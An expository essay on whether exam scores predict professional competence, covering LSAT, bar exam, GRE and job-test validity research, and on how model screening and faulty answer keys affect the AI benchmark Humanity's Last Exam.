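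Applicants to American law schools take the LSAT, a test of reading and reasoning, and their scores predict their first-year grades. To find out whether the scores also predict good legal work, Shultz and Zedeck identified 26 factors that make a lawyer effective, including negotiation, listening and practical judgement, and developed scales for rating lawyers on them. *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, their article on the study, concludes that LSAT scores and college grades mostly do not predict professional competence. The LSAT does not test legal knowledge, so this is weak evidence about exams that do.

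The bar exam is a closer parallel to an expert question set, and some states have at times let graduates of local law schools practise without it. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) studied four states that ended this exemption in the 1980s. Lawyers who had skipped the exam and lawyers who had passed it were disciplined at similar rates in their first ten years. Small differences appeared later and were still modest after twenty years. Public discipline is rare and mostly concerns misconduct, so a lawyer can draft poor contracts for decades without appearing in these figures.

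For researchers, the usual test is the GRE, which many American universities have required of doctoral applicants. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) found that scores correlated only weakly with later research output. Subject tests were better predictors than the general tests. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that general GRE scores predicted first-semester grades at Vanderbilt University, but not how many papers students published as first author. All these students had been good enough to be admitted, which makes any correlation harder to see.

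### Job knowledge tests, work samples and interviews

Industrial psychologists have compared test scores with job performance in hundreds of ordinary occupations. They report the correlation between the two as a validity coefficient, with performance usually rated by a supervisor. For two decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and lowered most of them.

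| Method | Observed correlation | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General cognitive ability test | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A job knowledge test covers what a person in the occupation should know, so it is the closest equivalent to an expert question set. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a motor. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by fixed rules.

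The first column shows the observed correlations from Sackett and colleagues. They are lower than either set of estimates because supervisors' ratings are inaccurate. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and no test can predict the random part of a rating. Sackett and colleagues put the reliability of the ratings at 0.60, and the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of that number. For job knowledge tests, this gives 0.31 / √0.60 = 0.40.

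On these figures, a written test of job knowledge predicts performance at least as well as watching somebody do part of the job. The coefficient for job knowledge varies between workplaces, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is above 0.23 in about nine out of ten. This is evidence against the view that written exams are irrelevant to work. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), the same researchers note that the best methods are generally those designed for a particular job. A broad test of academic knowledge would therefore probably predict performance less well.

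### Range restriction

Most of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from a second correction, for what statisticians call range restriction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will all be fairly similar, and the correlation between scores and performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts performance much less well among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

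If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, then the correlation among those hired is:

*r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

Suppose that the correlation between exam scores and job performance among all applicants, *r*, is 0.40, and the employer hires the half with the higher scores. The standard deviation of scores among the people hired, divided by that among all applicants, is *u*, which here is about 0.60. The correlation among the people hired is then 0.24 / √(1 − 0.16 × 0.64), or about 0.25. A researcher who knows *u* can reverse the calculation to recover 0.40.

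Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about what to do when *u* is unknown, as it is in most studies. Earlier researchers averaged *u* across the few studies that reported it and applied that average to the rest. Sackett and colleagues object that the two groups of studies are different. To calculate *u* directly, a researcher needs the scores of everyone who applied, but about 80% of studies test people who already have the job, and most of those people were hired on some other basis. If their employer picked the better half of applicants by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, *u* is about 0.92 and the correction is tiny. One European analysis of cognitive ability tests had values of *u* for 20 of its 120 studies, and its corrections raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, even though 78% of the studies had tested existing staff.

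Critics reply that existing staff are a narrower group than this suggests, because employers often evaluate tests they already use for hiring, poor workers leave, and the best ones get promoted to other jobs. The critics also argue that researchers shouldn't assume there is no range restriction just because they have no information about it, and that a deliberately cautious estimate is still biased. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answered one group of critics that strong restriction is uncommon in studies of existing staff, but they support the correction where researchers have the information it requires.

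The dispute matters most for cognitive ability tests, where Sackett and colleagues estimate 0.31 and Schmidt and Hunter estimate 0.51. For job knowledge tests, the largest correction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible raises their estimate from 0.40 to 0.44. If supervisors' ratings are less reliable than they assume, it rises to 0.47, which is almost Schmidt and Hunter's figure.

Range restriction also affects the studies of professionals. People who never pass the licensing exam normally can't treat patients, so the studies compare doctors with good scores to doctors with adequate ones. The difference in job performance between a licensed doctor and someone who failed every attempt is probably larger than any of the figures above.

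### What a correlation of 0.4 means

A correlation of 0.4 between job knowledge and job performance means that differences in job knowledge account for 16% of the variation in performance, because the share is the square of the correlation. The rest comes from everything the test does not capture.

We can also express the correlation as the chance that a person in the top half for scores is in the top half for performance. If both follow bell curves, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the arcsine in radians. With *r* = 0.4, this gives 0.5 + 0.412/3.142, or about 63%, compared with 50% for choosing people by coin toss. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.48 would give about 66%, so the long argument over corrections changes the result by about three in every 100 high scorers.

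Exceptional scores are more informative but still leave a lot of doubt. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the test, higher than about 98% of candidates, is expected to perform only 0.8 standard deviations above average on the job. This person still has about a 19% chance of being a below-average worker.

A company that uses such a test to hire a thousand people will get about 130 more good workers than if it had picked at random from applicants of every level. But the test is a weak guide when deciding whether to hire one particular person, and employers usually combine it with interviews and references.

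### From people to language models

Part of the correlation in these figures comes from characteristics of the people who took the exams. Like law graduates who take the bar exam, internists have already been screened for abilities their exam doesn't test, in their case by medical school and three years of supervised work. The people with the best scores are also often the most diligent, which helps them on the ward as well as in the exam.

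Suppose performance at work is the sum of *K*, the knowledge an exam measures, and *O*, everything else. Doctors' training gives them a fairly high minimum level of *O*, and their *O* may rise with *K* because the same habits improve both. The correlation between their exam scores and performance therefore includes some of the effect of *O*. A language model with a doctor's *K* could have any level of *O*, so it might forget what someone told it an hour ago or have more patience than any human.

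Psychologists distinguish between tests that sample the work and tests that are signs of some underlying quality. A question about which drug to give a patient with kidney failure samples a decision that doctors make, so a right answer is useful whether a person or a model gives it. A question about a bone in a hummingbird's tail is mostly a sign. A person who knows the answer has probably spent years with specimens and can do much else in a laboratory, but a model may have learned the answer from text alone. So the more a test relies on signs, the less its record of predicting people's job performance applies to models.

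After OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argued in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that language models solve problems differently from people, so the results reveal very little about how a model will handle the problems professionals face. Any two bar exam questions are more similar to each other than to a lawyer's real tasks, so a model that has read thousands of such questions can manage with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. Professional exams also put too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what models are best at.

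Some of their evidence suggested that GPT-4 had memorised answers. It solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. This seriously weakened claims about GPT-4, but it is not evidence about models that came years later, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

The bar exam essays show that a model's abilities can be distributed differently from a person's. According to the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, the researcher Martinez found that GPT-4 did particularly badly on essay writing compared with practising lawyers. Essays are closer to lawyers' daily work than multiple-choice questions are, so the overall score made GPT-4 look more like a lawyer than it was. Newer models write much better, but one has to test their writing to know this.

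Exam conditions also mean something different for a model. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify a person who brings in the answers, whatever the score. Recalling a thousand facts without notes is evidence that a person has studied for a long time and has the experience that usually comes with such recall. It is not evidence of that experience in a language model, because recall takes a model almost no effort.

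Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, adds that few people use language models to answer complex scientific questions like those in MMLU and GPQA. He objects that abilities such as responding to emotions get little attention because they are hard to measure. The Canadian complaints support his concern, since doctors' skill in talking to patients predicted complaints, but their multiple-choice scores barely predicted that skill. If knowledge is a poor predictor of communication skill even among people trained in the same profession, a model's high exam score gives us little reason to think it communicates either well or badly.

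The objection rules out applying the human coefficient of 0.40 to models, but models' scores may still correlate with the quality of their work. Developers who improve a model's reasoning may improve both its answers and its reports. Higher-scoring models would then usually do better work, for reasons unrelated to medical school or diligence. Scores may even predict more for models than for people. Comparisons across models would be subject to range restriction, as studies of employees are. If fifteen models all scored between 92% and 95%, a useful test could appear to predict almost nothing.

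## What discarding the questions that models answer does to a test

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) excludes most of the questions that leading AI models could already answer when it was being made. This practice, called model screening, keeps a new test difficult, but it also changes what a score means and raises the share of questions whose answer key is wrong.

### How a question got into HLE

In the procedure that *Humanity's Last Exam* describes, a contributor entered a question with its answer, and a program sent the question to several models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, which cannot process images. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the contributor's answer.

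An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. If six models guess blindly among five options, at least one will be right 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶), so requiring every model to fail would have discarded most of the questions that the models could answer only by guessing. With one correct answer allowed, 66% of such questions pass.

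About 13,000 questions passed, or 18.6% of the 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and HLE's makers expected a review to take three to five minutes. In a second round, organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the best questions. The public set has 2,500 questions, less than 4% of the number of attempts.

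### Earlier tests written to defeat a model

Language researchers had tried this years before. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a model reads two passages and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People were asked to write examples that would fool a particular model but not another person. Writers with no special training were very good at finding the model's weaknesses.

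AFLite, a program from 2020, removes easy questions from an existing set. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. A language model, the "adversary", turns each question into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists, discards the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few questions drop out. HLE's contributors could see whether the models had failed and change the question if they hadn't, so HLE's procedure is closer to that of *Adversarial NLI*.

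Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting examples that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. They noted that a test could be built entirely from the questions that a given model gets wrong. A model that answers 99% of a subject's questions correctly would score zero on a test built this way from its own mistakes.

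### What a low score means after screening

The models used to screen HLE's questions all scored below 10% at launch, partly because of that screening, as HLE's makers acknowledge. In about four out of five attempts, the question failed the screen, presumably because at least one model had answered it correctly. The same models thus did far better on the questions contributors first tried than on those that remained.

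A 2026 mathematics workshop shows how much a model's score can depend on the rule for discarding questions. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. They accepted a question if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. GPT-5.5, one of the five, solved 44 of the 100 in a single attempt. HLE's rule for exact answers would have removed all 44, leaving GPT-5.5 with a score of zero on questions by the same mathematicians.

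HLE consists of questions that several leading models of late 2024 failed to answer, so a newer model's score is the share of those questions it can answer. This is a reasonable measure of progress since then, but it has no fixed relation to how much of a subject the model knows. Similarly, if a medical school examined students only on questions the previous class had failed, a score of 30% would not show whether a student was fit to practise.

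Screening also removes evidence about ordinary work. Bowman and Dahl warn that it can leave a test without questions on skills that the task requires but the screening model already has. Most of a physician's decisions are fairly routine, and patients depend on the physician getting nearly all of them right. If a new model became worse at routine questions but better at obscure ones, its HLE score would rise.

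### Why the screened models did not score zero

Although every model had to fail every exact-answer question, o1 later scored 8.0%. This is partly because the rule for multiple choice was looser, and partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose a model has no chance of answering half of 1,000 questions correctly and a one-in-five chance on each of the others. It will answer about 100 correctly in the screening, and discarding those leaves 900. It still has a one-in-five chance on 400 of them, so on a second attempt it will get about 80 right, or 8.9%, without having improved. This is why HLE's makers warned about small changes in scores near zero. They could have lowered the scores further by screening repeatedly, but they chose to keep questions that models sometimes answer correctly.

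The Leipzig results show how large this variation can be. Ten models each tried every question once and left 41 unsolved. When three of those models then tried every question 20 times, they solved 25 of the 41. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, 19 of them no more than three times out of 20, and was right in only 15% of its attempts. If a model gets a question right three times in 20, a screen that gives that model one attempt has an 85% chance of keeping the question. A model's failure in the screen is therefore weak evidence that the question is beyond its ability.

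### Comparing models inside and outside the screen

Screening lowers the scores of the models used for it more than the scores of other models. In an extreme case, two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. If the testers keep only the questions that the first model fails, it will score zero and the second will score 80%. Real models' mistakes overlap considerably, so the distortion is smaller. Bowman and Dahl worried that this kind of screening would reward developers for making models that are different without being better.

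Phang and colleagues measured the effect by running AFLite on four language tests with 18 different adversaries. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. A model used as its own adversary usually fell several places and never rose. The researchers had trained these small models for each test, so the size of the effect may be different for the large general models in HLE's screen.

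One way to look for this bias is to compare the launch scores of o1, which was in the screen along with the closely related o1-mini and o1-preview, and DeepSeek-R1, which was not. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. The 0.7-point gap is smaller than the margin of error on either score, about 1.2 points.

These scores do not show whether DeepSeek-R1 knew more than o1 or whether screening made a difference. The two models may have been about equally good, with screening barely affecting o1, or o1 may have been clearly better and screening removed its advantage. Finding out would require testing both models on a random sample of all the questions that contributors entered, including those the screen rejected.

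Other models that were not used in the screen had mixed results. Grok 2 scored 3.2% on the text-only questions, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were both used in it. o3-mini scored 13.4%, mainly because of mathematics, where it scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. In the humanities, o3-mini did worse than o1. A general advantage for models left out of the screen would not produce this pattern, although it could still explain part of o3-mini's lead in mathematics.

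Later work also suggests that much of a question's difficulty is independent of the screening model. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made its 23 reasoning tasks difficult enough that two reference models scored below 70% on each. DeepSeek-R1, which was not a reference model, exceeded 70% on only three tasks. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which describes a program that generates research questions, repeated the screening with a weaker model. Of the questions originally kept, 78.8% passed again, so about a fifth depended on which model did the screening.

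Discarding questions that models answer correctly makes small differences between leading models harder to trust. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a science test from OpenAI whose makers discarded or reworked questions that the company's internal models answered correctly. They expect this to bias the test against those models. On the short-answer part, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, so even a slight bias could be larger than the gap between them.

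Such bias is hard to check for because the models also differ in ability. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared 15 models from the families used for filtering with three from other families. The paper attributed the difference between the two groups mainly to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group, not to the filtering.

This problem has become less important for HLE over time. GPT-5 and the leading models of 2026 came out after the screening, so their correct answers didn't cause any questions to be removed. They could still share some mistakes with earlier models from the same company.

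### Why questions with wrong answers pass

If a contributor enters a wrong answer, a model that solves the question correctly won't match the key, and the program will count the model's answer as wrong. The question then passes screening unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the contributor. Screening therefore removes most of the sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed, there would be 3,500 faulty questions among the 13,000 that went to reviewers, or 27%. If 3% had a wrong key, the share would be 16%. In general, the share of faulty questions after screening is the share before screening divided by the pass rate:

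0.05 / 0.186 ≈ 0.27

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- It treats each attempt as a separate question. A contributor whose question failed the screen could change it and try again, while a question with a wrong key would usually pass at once. If the 70,000 attempts represent only 35,000 questions and 5% of those had a wrong key, the share after screening would be about 13%.
- It assumes that no model ever agrees with a wrong key. Models sometimes do, for instance when they have learned the same mistake from a website.
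- It stops before the human review, which could have removed many of the errors. However, HLE's makers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

The calculation also works in reverse. The students who checked samples of HLE disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. If all of those answers were wrong and the review had removed no faulty questions, an error rate of 2.9% among the original attempts would produce this figure (0.154 × 0.186). The finished test could therefore contain many errors even if HLE's contributors were careful.

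The problem gets worse as models improve. Better screening models let fewer sound questions pass, but faulty ones pass as easily as before. If 3% of attempts have a wrong key and 6% of all attempts pass, half of the questions that remain will be faulty.

Some experimental evidence suggests that discarding the questions models answer leaves a higher proportion of flawed ones. Five people had labelled each example in two of the tests that Phang and colleagues filtered. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less these people agreed on the examples that remained. Low agreement can mean that an example is mislabelled, ambiguous or simply difficult, and the study could not separate these causes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found a similar concentration of flawed questions in old tests that models had nearly solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics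 problems, the share of questions that were badly written or had wrong answers was larger than the error rates reported for leading models.

Several corrections to the Leipzig questions fit the same explanation. The mathematicians corrected four of their answers during the later rounds of testing, and in three cases the new answer was the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

### Trivia and trick wording

To win a prize, a contributor to HLE had to find something that six models did not know or would misread. Advanced research can supply such questions, but obscure facts and confusing wording are easier to find. HLE's makers recognised that a question might stump models without testing advanced knowledge, and relied on reviewers to catch such questions.

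Under the instructions to reviewers, a question below graduate level could be acceptable if the models failed it, and a handful of riddles and questions about films and television were welcome. The second-round rubric had a category called "Easy questions models got wrong", which scored too low for inclusion. It also covered questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator.

The instructions also mention that models often got questions right after someone improved the formatting of the formulas or turned an image into text. Some questions had evidently passed the screen because of their presentation. Reviewers were supposed to fix this, but the example shows that screening cannot distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from its trouble reading the question.

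*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarises an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions in HLE by the research organisation FutureHouse. The auditors thought that the selection rule and the short reviews had favoured "gotcha" questions, such as which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year. A working chemist would seldom need to know this. The audit did not cover HLE's large mathematics section, so it cannot show how common such questions are there.

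The Leipzig organisers tried to prevent trick questions by telling contributors that models should not fail just because of a trivial misunderstanding, such as taking a variable called π for the number. They also required answers that nobody could guess and ruled out questions that were hard only because of the computation. Even so, after seeing the models' replies, many contributors revised their questions, including ones that had already passed the screen.

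### The case for screening

Without screening, a new set of closed questions may already be useless for comparing the best models when it comes out. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, on which the model Grok-3 scored 93.3% when the test was new. Bowman and Dahl report that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests from 2019, had to leave out most of the tasks that researchers proposed because the model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human workers.

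A harder test also needs fewer questions to detect an improvement, which matters because expert questions are expensive to write and check. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl note that detecting the smaller improvement reliably takes about a hundred times as many questions. Without the screen, HLE's reviewers would have had far more questions to read, most of which the leading models could already answer.

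This is a good reason to screen questions when the aim is to measure progress and compare new models. But the score still does not measure how much a model knows, and wrong answer keys remain a problem. Even screened sets do not stay difficult for long. By September 2026, the best models solved 91 of the 100 Leipzig questions in a single attempt, with web search and code execution, and there was only one question that no model had solved in any round.

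Test makers now also screen tests of professional work by removing the tasks that models do best. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be told apart. It kept only the ten groups of tasks on which three leading models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, did worst. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model is bad at most accounting work. Before this step, it had also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information, because there were few of them and they would have needed a person to reply to the model.

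Marro and colleagues propose a way to keep questions difficult without favouring faulty ones. One model writes a question and answers it, and the other models look for a specific error in the answer or a flaw in the question. If a panel of model judges disagrees about an objection, people decide, but they only have to check that point, not the whole solution. A single valid objection removes the question. In a trial with eight models in mathematics, the scores were stable and agreed well with those from conventional tests. The method only works where someone can demonstrate an error by pointing to one step, so it would be much harder to use for a question about the best treatment for a patient.

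## Checking answer keys that few experts can judge

Model screening lets most faulty questions through, so the number of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) depends heavily on how well people checked the answers afterwards. The exam's makers, the research organisation FutureHouse, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba have each audited it. Their estimates of the share of faulty questions range from about 15% to 29%, partly because they counted different things.

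### The dispute over chemistry and biology

FutureHouse checked the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions in HLE that have no image, using independent specialists and PaperQA2, its own program for searching scientific papers. According to Ríos, peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* gives a more exact figure, which amounts to about 93 questions.

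FutureHouse compared the answers with published papers, which can be wrong or describe slightly different conditions. A literature search also cannot confirm what a chemist knows only from the laboratory. But such an answer would usually turn up as unsupported, not contradicted, so unpublished knowledge can explain only part of the 29%. The audit covered 13% of the exam and none of its mathematics.

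*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes how HLE's organisers had students check a first sample of 200 questions. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then looked for patterns among the faulty questions, such as open-ended wording, rounded numbers, or authors who had had few questions accepted, and removed or revised similar questions. A second sample of 200 gave the final disagreement rate of 15.4%. A sample that size has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

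HLE's makers report a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several experts looked at each question. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

Counting a question as flawed whenever one reviewer rejects it exaggerates the error rate. If three specialists independently review a sound question and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one will reject it 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But dismissing a lone objection can hide a real error. HLE's makers describe cases in which only one reviewer knew an essential fact, such as a finding in a decades-old paper. In those cases the fact confirmed the official answer, but it could just as easily have contradicted it.

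### Repairing the whole exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside specialists separately judged each question, the answer supplied with it and the written explanation of the solution. Several AI models also tried each question eight times. Alibaba's experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

Two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to the flawed questions. A repair could not change what the question was meant to test. Alibaba's experts chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. They marked the other 689 as uncertain.

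The 1,832 questions did not necessarily all have wrong answers. Many repairs corrected only the explanation, which HLE's marking ignores. Uncertain questions are those the experts could not settle, and their answers may well be right. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could check the results reliably.

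The faults also differ by subject. Among the mathematics questions outside the accepted 668, more than 92% of the question texts were sound, but 37% of the answers and 66% of the explanations were wrong. Biology and medicine had almost the same pattern. In engineering and the humanities, the specialists could not verify about three-quarters of the explanations, though they found hardly any that were definitely wrong.

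The share of questions with a fault in the question or answer can be worked out from the models' scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the questions that had such a fault and 9.95 points on the exam as a whole. If no other questions changed, the faulty ones must make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the exam. Four other models give the same share. (All these scores leave out questions with images.)

This is well above the 15.4% that HLE's makers found, but not every fault makes the official answer wrong. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question texts concerned notation, formatting or terminology. A garbled formula can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the key is correct.

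### How the repairs changed the scores

The first four columns of figures below come from Zhai and colleagues. The last is a calculation from them that assumes the 26% share.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
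| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

The faulty questions had lowered all five models' scores on the whole exam by 8 to 10 points without changing their order. But Zhai and colleagues cite earlier research, including *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Gema and colleagues, as evidence that errors in a question set can affect how models rank.

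The faults also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because a correct answer given with high confidence counts as overconfidence when the key is wrong. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and 24% on the others. This is probably partly because some of the repaired questions were never very hard and had passed the original screening only because their keys were wrong. The other questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which must still have wrong answers.

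The repairs may also have moved the answer key towards what models tend to answer. Zhai and colleagues gave one model the earlier replies of other models and asked it for the correct answer, and another model then chose between the candidate repairs. Specialists made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues treat agreement among models as a signal rather than proof. Still, a specialist who is unsure and sees four models agree may side with them. The higher scores don't show that the new answers are right, because scores would also rise if the models' answers had led the specialists to accept a mistake. A better check would be to have experts solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

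Alibaba makes the Qwen models, so it has an interest in the results. There is no sign that the repairs favoured its models, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about as much as its competitors.

### Why the right answer can be hard to establish

Some of the errors Zhai and colleagues corrected were easy to prove. One mathematics question asked for the dimension of a space as a formula in *n*. Working out the cases for small *n* showed that the correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, not the official one. In a medical question, a patient had lost the function of the nerve that controls most of the eye's movements. The official answer was that the damage was in the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem, but the nerve starts in the midbrain, as any neuroanatomy textbook shows.

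A question about speculative decoding, a way of making language models faster, is more debatable. A small "draft" model proposes the next few words, and the main model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model for both roles. The original key gave a rate below 1, because graphics chips run the two roles with different routines, which produce slightly different numbers. The repaired answer is exactly 1, which follows from the method's formula. This is correct in theory, but an engineer who ran the check might well see a rate just under 1, as the contributor had claimed.

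HLE includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge that is not readily available online. For some of these, the only evidence for the answer is the contributor's word. If the contributor misread the experiment, a reviewer is unlikely to notice, and a literature search will not help. This is a problem for measuring research competence, because practical experience of this kind is part of what laboratories want from scientists.

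HLE's makers also say that some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that ask for the most plausible of the given options, and looked for published support for the answer as if the question were open-ended. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a correct answer to such a question may only be better than the alternatives the contributor thought of.

In other cases, competent people disagree. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* notes that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. The key can then contain only one side's view, so a good doctor on the other side will lose the mark. Removing these questions makes the score more accurate, but it also removes the situations where doctors most need judgement. Keeping only the questions that testers can verify also changes what the exam covers. Zhai and colleagues could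 settle far more in mathematics than in engineering, so an exam made only of their verified questions would contain even less engineering than HLE's 4%.

### Comparing the remedies

The best way to check an answer key in most subjects is to have several experts solve each question without seeing the official answer. Suppose two experts each get a question wrong 20% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). But experts' mistakes are often related, because people in a small field learned from the same teachers and books. The method is also expensive, and for some HLE questions it would be hard to find even two suitable people.

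Letting a question's writer reply to objections is cheaper and can bring in knowledge that the reviewers lack. But HLE's question writers had prize money at stake, and people are often reluctant to admit mistakes. It would be safer to let the writer present evidence and have someone else decide.

Models can check thousands of questions in a day, so they are useful for finding ones that people should recheck. If several strong models reject the official answer and agree on another, a specialist has good reason to work through the question. Low confidence may also be a sign of a faulty question. After Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question texts, the models' average confidence in their answers to those questions rose by 2 to 11 points.

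Letting the models vote on the answer is much riskier because, as SuperGPQA found, their mistakes are not independent. If most models made the same mistake, the vote would replace a correct answer with their wrong one and raise their scores. Voting would corrupt the answer key on questions where a specialist knows better than all the models, and those questions are the most valuable for comparing models with experts.

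In mathematics, a formal proof avoids most of these problems. The author writes the question and its solution in a language that a computer program can check line by line. Someone still has to confirm that the formal version matches the original question, but this is usually easier than checking a long proof. Formal proofs could cover a large part of HLE, but not questions like where the eye patient's brain was damaged.

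Under adversarial critique, which Marro and colleagues proposed, an answer is rejected if critics can demonstrate a single error in it. This would have worked well for the dimension formula, where one value of *n* is enough to refute the key. For the speculative decoding question, the critics would have disagreed about whether it concerned theory or practice, and a person would have had to decide.

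HLE's organisers also ran a public bug bounty after the release, rewarding people for reporting errors. They checked each report, asking the question's author where appropriate. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. Regular corrections improve the answer key but make it harder to compare scores from different dates.

### The noise ceiling

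Wrong answers limit the score that even a perfect test-taker can expect. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers in the key are wrong. On the sound questions, a model is right at a rate *a*. On the rest, it gets a mark only when its reply happens to match the wrong key, at a rate *m*. Its score is then:

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

A perfect model has an *a* of 1 and an *m* of 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. If the 15.4% disagreement rate is the true error rate, the ceiling for HLE is 84.6%. A model that scores 74% would then answer 87% of the sound questions correctly (0.74 / 0.846).

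The result depends a good deal on *e*, which the audit measured only roughly. A score of 74% implies 82% on the sound questions if the error rate is 10%, and 92.5% if it is 20%. The true error rate could be lower than the disagreement rate if the students were sometimes wrong, or higher if they accepted some of the authors' mistakes.

The value of *m* matters less. Before the repairs, models matched the key on 8% to 20% of the faulty questions in the table, and some of those answers were actually correct. If *m* is 15%, a score of 74% implies 85% instead of 87%.

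Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. When HLE launched, o1 scored 8.0%, and correcting for a 15.4% error rate would have raised its score by only 1.5 points. For a model that scores 74%, the same correction would add 13 points. HLE's makers argued that their disagreement rate was in line with those of other well-known tests, which was a fair defence when every model scored below 10%.

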